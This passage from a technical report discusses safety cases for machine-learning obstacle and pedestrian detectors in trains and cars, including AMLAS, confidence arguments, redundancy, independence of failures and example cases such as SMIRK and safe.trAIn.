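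The scores also depend on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the standard practice for image classifiers, which is to treat one collection as familiar, often the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and use other collections as the unfamiliar inputs. The "near" collections contain similar photographs of other objects, while the "far" ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Evidence that a detector can tell a photograph of a truck from a handwritten 7 is not evidence that it can recognise a mattress on a railway line as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues selected the features that worked best for one unfamiliar collection, detection of that collection improved, but detection of others got worse.

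A railway can choose its own unfamiliar objects, such as mattresses, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys, and keep them out of the training data for use in testing. The score would be far more relevant than one based on handwritten digits, but it would still cover only objects that someone had thought of. Once the developers have seen the results, they will also be tempted to add those objects to the training data. If they do, the team will need new objects for the next test.

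## How the written argument joins the evidence

Suppose the train's makers have counted the misses in 2,000 staged encounters, proved local robustness for a few hundred images, and built a check that flags unfamiliar inputs. None of this shows by itself that the train is safe, so the makers have to explain which claim each result supports and why those claims are enough to conclude that it is.

### Five claims beneath the contract

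Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, put the safety contract between assumptions and guarantees at the top of the argument. The makers support it by arguing that they have found the component's weaknesses and either reduced them or stopped them from causing harm. Another part of the safety case covers hardware faults and ordinary programming errors. Five claims sit below the contract, about requirements, data, design, measured performance and operation.

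The makers first claim that their requirements are complete. To support this claim, they have to define the inputs the detector may receive, turn "misses at most 1 in 100 obstacles" into properties they can measure, and state the detector's known limits. The people who design the rest of the train need to know these limits. If the detector can't find a dog beyond 200 metres, someone has to decide whether the train may travel too fast to stop within 200 metres.

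The claim about data is that the images are a suitable selection of what the train will meet and that their labels are accurate. Computer-generated images have fewer labelling errors, so they strengthen the support for accurate labels, but they weaken the support for a suitable selection because they may not look like the real line.

In the design part of the argument, the makers argue that this type of model can do the task, that their training method reduces its weaknesses, and that other parts of the system catch some of the remaining errors. For example, a simple check might reject a detection if the object appears to have moved impossibly far between two frames. Burton and Herd want evidence of which errors such checks catch, and how many. The makers also have to show that the detector behaves the same way on the train's computer as it did during development.

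Most test results and proofs support the claim about measured performance. Some show that the detector meets its overall requirement, and others concern individual properties such as robustness to noise. The overall test also checks the list of properties, because the list was wrong if the detector has every property on it and still misses too many obstacles.

The last claim is that the operator will notice and deal with problems that appear in service. To do this, the operator needs technical measures, such as monitoring for domain shift, and procedures for recording data, restricting the train's use and updating the model. An update that fixes one weakness must not make another unacceptably worse.

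### The six stages of AMLAS

Burton and Herd describe a finished argument. AMLAS, the University of York process that AMLAS-r would extend, sets out how to produce one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into six stages. Each stage has a goal structure with blanks that developers fill in with their own claims and documents.

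| Stage | What developers must produce | Closest claim in Burton and Herd |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the component, the system and the environment | The context of the contract |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results showing that they capture the safety requirements | Requirements |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team made the data; validation results | Data |
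| 4. Learning | The model; a log of development decisions; internal test results | Design |
| 5. Verification | Results of tests or proofs on data the developers have not used; a justification of those data | Measured performance |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings; a check of the hardware; results of tests in the complete system | Operation, and part of design |

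Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. In the first stage, the developers require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second replaces these limits with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard measure combines missed objects, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. The detector has to reach the same score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels can be combined in 1,728 ways, and the data must include every combination that can occur. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers remove signs that UK roads don't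 have. They also add artificial images because too few of the originals show heavy rain.

The developers then train many candidate models and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. For verification, they add images that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The car's computer needs a simplified version of the model that stores its weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification tests on that version.

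Replacing three limits with one score is a weak step in the argument, because a detector can keep its score of 0.90 while missing more signs if it locates the others more accurately. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to show that the original limits still hold at the chosen score.

The York process and Burton and Herd's structure are similar in most respects. Both start from the hazards of the whole system, treat the data as part of the specification, and have developers repeat earlier work when a test goes badly. Neither gives a rule for how much evidence is enough. One data requirement in the stop-sign example is that the images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera, but no formula determines when they are.

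The developers in the example also collect equal numbers of each kind of sign and deliberately fill the verification data with hard cases. The measured failure rate therefore applies to the road only after someone weights it by the operational profile.

A template with blanks makes it easy to write a safety case that looks complete. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact and cases produced as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. He expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools, and in his method, developers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

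### A separate argument for confidence

A test report can be wrong because the testers skipped a step or tested the wrong version. If the makers address every such concern inside the safety argument, it becomes too long for an assessor to find the hazards in it. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, therefore proposes splitting it into a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to trust those claims.

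The author attaches the confidence argument to the links in the diagram, because each link is something the author asserts. A link from a claim to a list of hazards means that the list is the right context, a link to a test report means that the evidence supports the claim, and a link to the claims below it means that the inference is sound. For each assertion, the author has to give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining doubts, and show that those doubts are too small to cause concern. Evidence needs two such arguments, one that it is free of errors and another, usually harder to make, that it is the right kind of evidence.

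Hawkins and colleagues accept a remaining doubt if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety case hardly depends on it. In their example of an insulin pump, a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The makers can accept this doubt because nobody has reported such a fault in the program, and because tests of the pump would reveal an incorrect document.

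If a doubt is too large, the makers can change the design, restrict the system's use, add an independent line of argument, or collect more evidence. They could collect evidence forever, so the effort should match the risk that the doubt creates, which experts have to judge.

### Out-of-distribution detection as a test of the method

Suppose the train's detector misses 1.4% of obstacles in a new, harder test. The makers claim that out-of-distribution detection makes it safe enough, because the train slows down whenever this check flags an image and can then stop in time. The check has to flag at least 29% of the misses to bring 1.4% down to the permitted 1%. Burton and Herd examine the same kind of claim for a network that recognises pedestrians, and most of the doubts below come from their analysis.

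The context is the definition of "unfamiliar". The makers need to know which inputs count as familiar, and they have to assume that unfamiliar ones will occur on the line and cause misses. They can support this with a list of the conditions in the training data and with records of objects found on the track. But the definition depends on how the requirements claim describes the detector's inputs. If that description leaves out people lying down, the makers can't say whether a person lying between the rails counts as familiar, and the same gap weakens two branches of the safety case.

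To gather evidence, the team shows the detector unfamiliar objects and counts how many misses the check flags. The makers can defend the accuracy of this evidence by recording the software version and having a second team check the labels. Its relevance is more doubtful, because somebody chose the objects. Real examples are rare, so Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests that include artificial images. The makers then have to argue that these images resemble real ones.

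The inference is that flagging unfamiliar inputs reduces misses enough. Let $m$ be the miss rate without the check, $u$ the share of misses that unfamiliar inputs cause, and $c$ the share of those that the check flags. If the makers take no credit for lucky false alarms, the remaining miss rate is

$$m_{\text{left}} = m\,(1-u\,c)$$

If unfamiliar inputs cause half the misses, the check must flag at least 57% of them. If they cause only a quarter, even a perfect check leaves a miss rate of 1.05%, so the claim is false however good the experiment was. The makers therefore need to know why the detector missed each obstacle. Burton and Herd warn that a network's errors are difficult to connect to their causes, and recommend targeted experiments to find out how much unfamiliar inputs matter.

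In the more favourable case, where $u$ is one half, the check would have to flag at least 16 of 20 misses caused by unfamiliar inputs to show with 95% confidence that $c$ is above 57%. At these rates, the team would need about 2,900 encounters to collect 20 such misses.

An assessor should reject the claim as it stands, because neither of Hawkins and colleagues' two grounds for accepting a doubt applies here. In the runway experiment, a similar check was barely better than chance at finding the network's errors, which is evidence against the claim. The safety case also depends heavily on the check, because the detector doesn't meet its target without it.

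The makers can still fit a second sensor, lower the train's speed, or improve the detector until it meets the target on its own. If they improve the detector, they could keep the check as an extra precaution. The evidence for the check would be just as weak, but the safety case would no longer depend on it.

### Four levels of uncertainty

More testing resolves only some kinds of doubt about the check. Burton and Herd sort the doubts with a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The table applies the scale to the earlier test with 14 misses in 2,000 encounters.

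| Level | What is uncertain | For the train | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the detector will miss the next obstacle, if its miss rate is known | Calculate the variance |
| 2 | How well the evidence supports a figure | Whether the true miss rate is close to the measured 0.7% | Calculate a 95% confidence interval, here about 0.4% to 1.2% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the staged encounters resemble those on the line | Compare them with records and perhaps state a degree of belief |
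| 4 | Whether anyone understands what produces the outcomes | Whether the list of conditions and obstacles contains the ones that matter | Judge which explanation is more plausible |

To calculate a probability, engineers need to know the possible outcomes and have a model of what produces them. At the first two levels they take both as given. The formula for a confidence interval, for example, assumes that the encounters are independent draws from the right population. At the third level they ask whether that assumption is true. They can still express their opinion as a number, but the number is a degree of belief rather than a measurement.

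At the fourth level, engineers are unsure what the possible outcomes are. To estimate the probability that their list of obstacles is incomplete, they would need a model of how such lists come to be incomplete. That model would be open to the same doubt, and so would any estimate of its reliability. Engineers can sometimes say that one explanation is better supported than another, but they can't measure by how much.

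A larger test would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't complete the list of obstacles. Burton and Herd note that people who work only from within the system can't resolve this kind of ignorance. That takes someone with other knowledge, such as staff at a neighbouring railway that has already encountered an obstacle nobody had listed.

Uncertainty can be mild or severe at any level. Burton and Herd hold that an argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty in its assertions is at most mild at all four levels. The claim about out-of-distribution detection is weak at the third level, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, and at the fourth, because nobody can define them precisely.

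### A second channel

If the makers can't show that the learned detector is good enough, they can try to make the train depend on it less. Suppose a second channel, such as a laser scanner, looks for obstacles, and the train brakes if either channel reports one. A collision then requires both to miss. If each misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the second channel misses 10% of the obstacles that the first misses, together they miss 1 in 1,000.

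The pair could also meet the 1% limit with a much weaker detector. If the second channel misses 20% of what the detector misses, the detector could miss 5%. There would be more false alarms, because the train brakes when either channel raises one. If the train braked only when both channels agreed, two independent channels that each miss 1% would together miss almost 2%, which is worse than either alone.

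Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for systems of this kind, in which simpler "guards" monitor a learned sensor. One guard checks the environment for problems such as bad light. Another looks for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, such as an answer that changes when the image changes slightly. A third checks whether the system's behaviour stays within set bounds. The templates keep machine learning out of the guards because the safety case depends more on the guards than on the sensor.

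A guard works only if engineers can describe a region of operation that is safe and useful, detect when the system is about to leave it, and bring the system back quickly enough. A detector whose outputs change erratically within the permitted region may never trigger the guard.

#### Why tests can't show independence

Even if neither channel affects the other, both may be less reliable in the same situations. Suppose a tenth of encounters with obstacles happen in fog, where each channel misses 9.1% of them, and each misses 0.1% the rest of the time. Each channel then misses 1% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels still miss the same obstacle in about 1 in 1,200 encounters, roughly eight times as often as you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

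Butler and Finelli objected to the independence assumption in the case of software that several teams write separately from one specification. Their algebra, applied to two channels that fail in events $A$ and $B$, gives

$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \big[P(A \wedge B)-P(A)\,P(B)\big]$$

Engineers can calculate the first term from separate tests of each channel. The bracket is zero only if the channels fail independently. In the example where the second channel misses 10% of what the first misses, the first term is 0.0001 and the bracket is 0.0009, so separate tests reveal only a tenth of the rate at which both channels fail together. To measure the bracket, engineers have to observe these joint failures, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

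For very strict reliability targets, checking whether versions of a program fail independently takes far too much testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, double failures would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show none. The engineers would conclude that the versions are independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

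Experiments on less reliable programs have found that the assumption of independent failures is false. Butler and Finelli describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs have an even more obvious reason to fail together, because neither has learned from anything missing from those photographs.

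#### Replies to the objection

One reply is to claim less than full independence. Bloomfield and colleagues require evidence that failures are independent or, as they consider more likely, that the dependence between them is below some limit. The makers list what could make both channels fail, such as rain, shared data or a common power supply, and present an argument about each. The templates show why this matters. If five sensors each find 90% of objects independently, a majority of them finds 99.1%. But if none of the sensors learned to recognise a kind of object that makes up 2% of the total, the majority can't find more than 98%.

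Physical differences can provide good reasons to expect few shared failures. Butler and Finelli themselves find it reasonable to assume that hardware faults are independent in computers with separate housings and power supplies, although nobody can prove it. A laser scanner that reports any solid object above the rails can detect a paraglider without earlier examples of one, but thick fog impairs both the scanner and the camera. This kind of argument does not establish how often both sensors will miss the same object.

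The train's makers can also measure double misses directly, because their target is much easier to meet than an aircraft's. To show with 95% confidence that both channels miss the same obstacle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, they need 2,995 encounters without a double miss. Testing the second channel only on obstacles that the first has missed saves hardly any work. The second channel would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show that it misses less than 10% of them, and if the first channel misses 1% of obstacles, it takes about 2,900 encounters to produce 29 misses. The team could produce misses faster by staging hard encounters, but it would then have to argue that those misses resemble the ones that occur in service.

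*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) offers a way to shorten very long tests. Careful development gives engineers a reason to believe, before testing, that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% sure that it has none and then see $n$ hours without a failure, they can expect another $10n$ hours without a critical failure. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 5%, the chance of a critical failure in that time is about 3.6%. Without the test it could have been as high as 5%, so most of the confidence comes from their prior belief.

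Bloomfield and Rushby's method addresses the complaint that testing takes too long, but it doesn't show that two channels are independent. It also suits the conventional software in a guard better than the learned detector, because nobody can be 95% sure that the detector never misses an obstacle after it has missed some in testing.

### Arguing two things side by side

In safety engineering, makers must often reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. Some safety researchers propose that the safety case for a learned component should argue both that its risk is ALARP and that the component meets a numerical target.

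The argument needs both claims because a detector can satisfy one without the other. If the best detector anyone can build misses 2% of obstacles, its makers have done everything practicable, but the train is still not safe enough. If a detector misses 0.7% and a cheap lens heater would reduce this to 0.5%, the detector meets the target, but its makers have left out an obvious improvement.

The two claims also use different evidence. Training choices and the tests used to improve the model support the claim that the developers did what was practicable. The claim that the model meets its target needs a test that played no part in development, because once a team has adjusted a model until it passes a test, the result is no longer an unbiased estimate of the model's performance. In-service monitoring and the definition of the operational design domain support both claims.

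This division partly answers how much evidence is enough. Nobody knows what robustness score corresponds to a miss rate of 1%, so any fixed threshold for the score would be arbitrary. Under the proposal, instead of setting one, the team works on robustness for as long as the improvements are worth the effort, and uses the separate test to check whether the detector meets the target.

An assessor can challenge both halves of the argument. To show that no worthwhile safety measure remains, the makers would have to know how well each possible measure works, and little is yet known about this for learned components. The numerical half needs a defensible target for the failure rate. A target based on human drivers may allow a higher rate than one requiring that the train not noticeably add to people's ordinary risk of death. The numerical half also depends on every assumption behind the statistical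 test, including those at the third and fourth of Dow's levels.

### When no convincing case is possible

In 2023, Burton and Herd concluded that the chance of making a convincing safety case depends on how uncertain the environment, the task and the model are. If the environment and task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the model well, they may eventually gather enough evidence. They might also succeed with a deep neural network that nobody can interpret if the task is simple and well defined. If all three are highly uncertain, Burton and Herd considered a convincing case "not conceivable" with the methods and technologies of the time.

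A camera-based detector in open city traffic seems to fall into that last group. Streets contain an endless variety of objects, "pedestrian" has no complete definition, and the network is a black box.

They propose restricting the use of the system until the case becomes possible. Burton had already written in 2022 that many applications would need narrower operating conditions or lower expectations of availability. An earlier project shows that restriction can work. Burton and Herd consider its case for a simple learned function convincing and comprehensive, because the relevant properties of both the environment and the model could be established with high certainty.

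The operator might begin by running the train on a fenced line in daylight. The makers could require the detector to report every obstacle, which removes the need to define a person. The train could also run more slowly. Halving its speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter with the same braking force, so the detector can report an obstacle later, when it is closer and looks larger.

These restrictions cost money and make the train less useful. Burton and Herd would lift them gradually as experience reduces the uncertainty, with a new review of the safety case each time. The operator would have to tighten them again if experience contradicted an assumption.

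Later work has made such cases more systematic but has not removed the difficulty. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues' open questions still included how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data criteria in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The same year, Thomas and Conrad published a plan to divide a train's domain into small parts, which is similar to Burton and Herd's remedy.

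Burton and Herd also give no measure of how complex an environment or task is, and they call for research on one. Until one exists, if the makers and their assessor disagree about whether a fenced line in daylight is simple enough, they can't settle it by calculation.

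## Published safety cases in cars, trains, aircraft and medicine

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public, partly because of legal liability. The Swedish researchers Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an open example with industry partners and published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were liable, so before publication the researchers removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

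### An emergency brake that exists only in a simulator

SMIRK makes a car brake for pedestrians, but only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would reach an object in less than 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

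The top claim is that the component that recognises pedestrians meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. The team limited this domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a car doing at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. Even for a domain this small, the York process, AMLAS, required 34 separate documents and pieces of evidence.

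The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about sudden braking at full force. SMIRK therefore leaves braking to the driver when the second network rejects a detection as unfamiliar. The table shows how this check changed the results on 208,884 images not used in training.

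| Measure | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the check, which also makes it miss about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often drivers would brake in time by themselves, which the tests didn't measure.

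In the last row of the table, the team compared its results with a limit of 3%, but the written requirement allows only 1% of five-frame runs to contain two or more misses. The measured 2.3% meets the first limit but not the second. An assessor would have to ask which limit the car's safety depends on.

These images contain only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The paper's tables show that 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections were of the road worker, all within 50 metres. He appears in about a third of the pedestrian images, so with the check he goes undetected about 9% of the time at that distance. That is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures is well below it. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which may be why the check classed him as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues did test the limits separately for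 children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the results were within the limits.

The number of images also exaggerates the evidence, because the images are frames from fewer than 1,900 scripted scenes. In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Both count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK brake. The 25 scenarios weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of such scenarios.

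Several steps in the case depend on judgement. The team took its 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed it was workable for SMIRK. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification, and their approval is the main evidence that both are right. The argument that the data are complete holds only for the simulator, where nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it. To test for ghost braking, the team added cubes, cones and other basic shapes, whereas a real country road has animals, bins and signposts. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that even this very restricted domain led to a huge safety argument, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

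### A simpler model and a stronger case

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021), written at the research organisation Fraunhofer and at Porsche, describes a component that is much easier to make a safety argument for. Microphones in a car's wheel arches record tyre noise, and a learned classifier decides whether the road is dry. The car uses the result to adjust systems such as its suspension or spoiler.

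In an earlier version, limits elsewhere in the car kept a wrong answer from the classifier from doing much harm, so ordinary quality management was enough. The team then wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. The classifier therefore needed its own safety requirement, which was that it must not report a dry road when the road isn't dry. The requirement is at level B, the second lowest of four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by faults.

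The classifier's only dangerous error is reporting that a road is dry when it isn't. The opposite error just makes the car more cautious than necessary, so the designers could make the classifier pessimistic. It combines readings from several microphones over several moments before it reports a dry road, and it chooses "not dry" whenever the evidence conflicts. The train's obstacle detector has no such safe default, because unnecessary emergency braking is also a hazard.

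The classifier works by comparing sounds. It converts each recording into a list of features $z$ and measures the distance to a prototype $p$, a typical dry-road sound learned from data. It reports a dry road only if

$$\|z-p\| \leq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. If a disturbance changes the features to $z'$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|z'-p\| \;\geq\; \|z-p\|-\|z'-z\|$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and a wet road produces a sound at a distance of 1.3. No disturbance that moves the features by less than 0.3 can make the classifier report a dry road. Proving a similar guarantee for an image network requires a specialised verifier, but here it follows from one line of geometry.

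Engineers could also examine the prototype and confirm that it matched what they knew about how dry roads sound. Because the output changes smoothly with factors such as tread depth, they needed far fewer road tests to cover the range of each factor.

The guarantee applies only to the extracted features, not the raw sound, and only while the prototype stays where it is. The classifier moves its prototype to suit the driving situation, and the team found that this sometimes shifted it towards the sounds of roads that weren't dry. The classifier also performs poorly on completely new types of road surface. The team proposed adding out-of-distribution detection and a measure of uncertainty, and relied on the training data and test results to address the remaining doubts.

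The safety case relied on expert judgement mainly in its list of conditions. The team listed everything that affects the sound, from rubber mixture and tyre pressure to the road surface, which gave far too many combinations to test. Experts then reduced the list. They kept only the smallest and largest tyre sizes, for example, because they saw no way for size to interact with other factors. The team checked these decisions with field tests on the road and extended the list if a test produced a result that the listed conditions didn't account for.

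Burton and colleagues make a strong case for why the classifier should behave predictably, but their paper gives no error rates. It also leaves open what statistical performance the classifier should have to demonstrate and when testing may stop. They recommend that a qualified outsider evaluate the argument. Burton and Herd's 2023 paper judges the case favourably, but it doesn't meet that recommendation because Simon Burton co-wrote both papers.

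### What the standards for cars ask for

Neither of these cases could rely on ISO 26262 alone. Burton and colleagues explain that this standard assumes engineers can evaluate software through qualitative measures such as reviews and prescribed test methods. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, requires developers to test the hazardous scenarios they know about and look for ones they don't. They may accept the remaining risk once they judge the chance of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario to be small enough. ISO 21448 calls for numerical targets, but developers have to set them for each function.

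ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. The following month BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector that illustrates the York process. The specification requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its origin, analyse how gaps in the data could violate the requirements, and give every test a pass or fail criterion. They must also justify their choice of technology and argue that their safety measures are effective. The specification sets no failure rate. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it doesn't specify the AI safety requirements either, so developers have to write their own and then show that they have met them.

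The example shows how a team can derive a detector requirement from a safety target for the whole car. The team starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. This gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera records many frames of each sign, the team then works out how many of those frames the detector needs to get right. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

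The step from signs to frames is the weakest. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames of each sign. A detector that misses 5% of frames independently has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of missing a sign in all 10. A detector that misses one sign in 20 completely and sees the others in every frame also scores 95%. Under the frame-based requirement, the two detectors count as equally safe. SMIRK's limit on misses within five consecutive frames is one way to tell them apart.

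Hawkins also gives an example of a robustness result. The detector has to cope with fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team added artificial haze to images and found that the chosen model kept its required score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. To be complete, the argument also needs evidence of what visibility on a real road corresponds to 0.5 and how well human drivers recognise stop signs at that visibility.

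### A driverless regional train

European railway Regulation 402/2013 gives applicants three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and Thomas and Conrad explain how each applies to obstacle detection. Applicants can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning. EN 50716, the railway software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on approving it, and TÜV Rheinland's report on safe.trAIn also found no concrete standards for AI-based perception on trains. Applicants can instead compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe, but driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. The third way is to estimate the risk explicitly from the severity and frequency of accidents.

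The safe.trAIn project had to choose a target under these rules. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a presentation of the results, gives the aim as "overall as good as driver". Regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so the project measured failures per encounter instead of per hour. If $d$ is the number of hazardous obstacles that a train meets per hour and $q$ is the probability of failure on demand, the rate of missed obstacles is

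$$h = d \times q$$

Suppose a train meets one such obstacle every 10,000 hours. With $q$ at 1%, the detector misses one obstacle per million hours on average, so a target that sounds lenient can still give a low accident rate. But the target is only as reliable as the estimate of $d$, and Thomas and Conrad list how to use data on obstacle frequency properly among the questions still under discussion.

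The 1% figure comes from ATO-Risk, an earlier German research project on the risks of automatic train operation, and from further analysis by safe.trAIn. Of the two published accounts, Zeller presents it as the result of a comparison with a reference system, the driver, while Thomas and Conrad describe it under explicit risk estimation. This matters because new evidence about how drivers perform could change a target based on the driver, whereas a target based on a risk estimate should change with the frequency of obstacles and the harm they cause.

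#### The driver as a yardstick

Thomas and Conrad report that a simple approach, which assumes that a driver makes an error about once in 1,000 hours, would lead to comparatively strict targets for a perception system. They contrast it with a 2024 study of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues, which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. On that evidence, a machine would have a much easier target to meet in order to match a driver.

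The main reason is probably the braking distance. A train travelling at 120 km/h that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 560 metres to stop, and a driver may not recognise a person on the track from that far away. This makes the 30% hard to compare with the 1% target, which counts only encounters in which braking still helps. Suppose 100 trains are heading for an obstacle and the drivers stop 30 of them in time. The drivers could have missed anywhere from none to 70% of the obstacles that count, depending on how many of the other 70 came into view early enough for a train to stop.

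To address the lack of data, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) published 711 measurements of train drivers from controlled experiments in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*. The data include reaction time and distance to the obstacle at various speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. They argue that the regulation allows a simplified approval if the machine has "similar" functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces, but acknowledge that the machine takes over only a limited set of the driver's mental tasks. Drivers may also be more alert in an experiment than on an ordinary shift, which would make the benchmark too strict.

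People also disagree about what the driver's job is. According to Zeller, German operating rules require the driver to keep the train from harm. The project added protecting people on the track as a separate objective, because the public would probably not accept driverless trains without it. A comparison based only on the driver's formal duty would leave out the people most likely to die in a collision.

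#### Five lines of argument

The project's safety case is based on its development process, redundancy, testing, monitoring in operation, and an understanding of why the system behaves as it does.

The argument about process starts with a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness. For each, the team sets goals for this particular train and collects evidence that it has met them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which introduced the method, demonstrates it on the track detector, a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track. Zeller and Schnitzer found existing methods for many of the problems, but they could not show that artificial images were close enough to real ones or that the detector was reliable in unusual situations. The project did not address uncertainty in the model's output.

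The system gets redundancy from different sensors and methods. It combines learned detectors with one that doesn't use AI, takes data from cameras and laser scanners, and uses a map and satellite positioning to help locate the track. The argument is that these components are unlikely to miss the same obstacle.

To show that the system gives right answers for the right reasons, the team used methods that reveal what a network responds to. One highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and the team measured how much these overlapped with the track. Another tests whether a network has learned a concept that people understand, such as a vehicle or a person on the rails. The team found both concepts in the obstacle detector, but with identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the network was responding to a context they share. If that context is the surrounding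 track, the network may be recognising scenes where obstacles usually appear instead of the obstacles themselves. The experts who interpret such results have no clear guidelines on what score is good enough.

For the testing argument, the team ran the software in a virtual test environment and combined the results with data from real sensors. For monitoring, the team developed a method that compares each part of an image with examples of the objects listed in the operational design domain. The method correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as unlisted. It also flags listed objects whose usual features are hidden, such as a person in an unusual pose.

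Zeller explains that the strengths of one argument should compensate for weaknesses in another, but gives no rule for how much. In unusual situations, several arguments are weak at once. Testers need a way to find these situations in advance, and the monitor needs to detect the ones they miss. Zeller and Schnitzer could not demonstrate that either was reliable enough. The testing and monitoring arguments therefore cannot compensate for each other in these situations, so the safety case has to rely more on redundancy. The project produced an example safety case of limited scope and had it assessed, but the assessment is not approval to run a train.

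#### Counting the rest of the railway

Other projects have tried to quantify more of the risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes an obstacle detection system with redundant channels for driverless freight trains, and uses statistical tests to estimate its rate of hazardous failures. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is very difficult to test.

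Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies existing railway safety barriers that can partly or completely prevent harm when an automated function fails, and uses them to calculate how reliable each function must be. Because engineers designed these barriers for trains with drivers, the analysis also assesses how well they would work without one. The results again assume that the barriers are fully independent of the automated functions. Any barrier that relied on the same map or position data as the train's automation would provide less protection than calculated.

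### Aircraft

Aviation has detailed proposals for approving learned components but was slow to agree on a standard. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, have been writing a process standard for AI in aeronautical products, ED-324/ARP6983. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found in January 2025 that it had not appeared.

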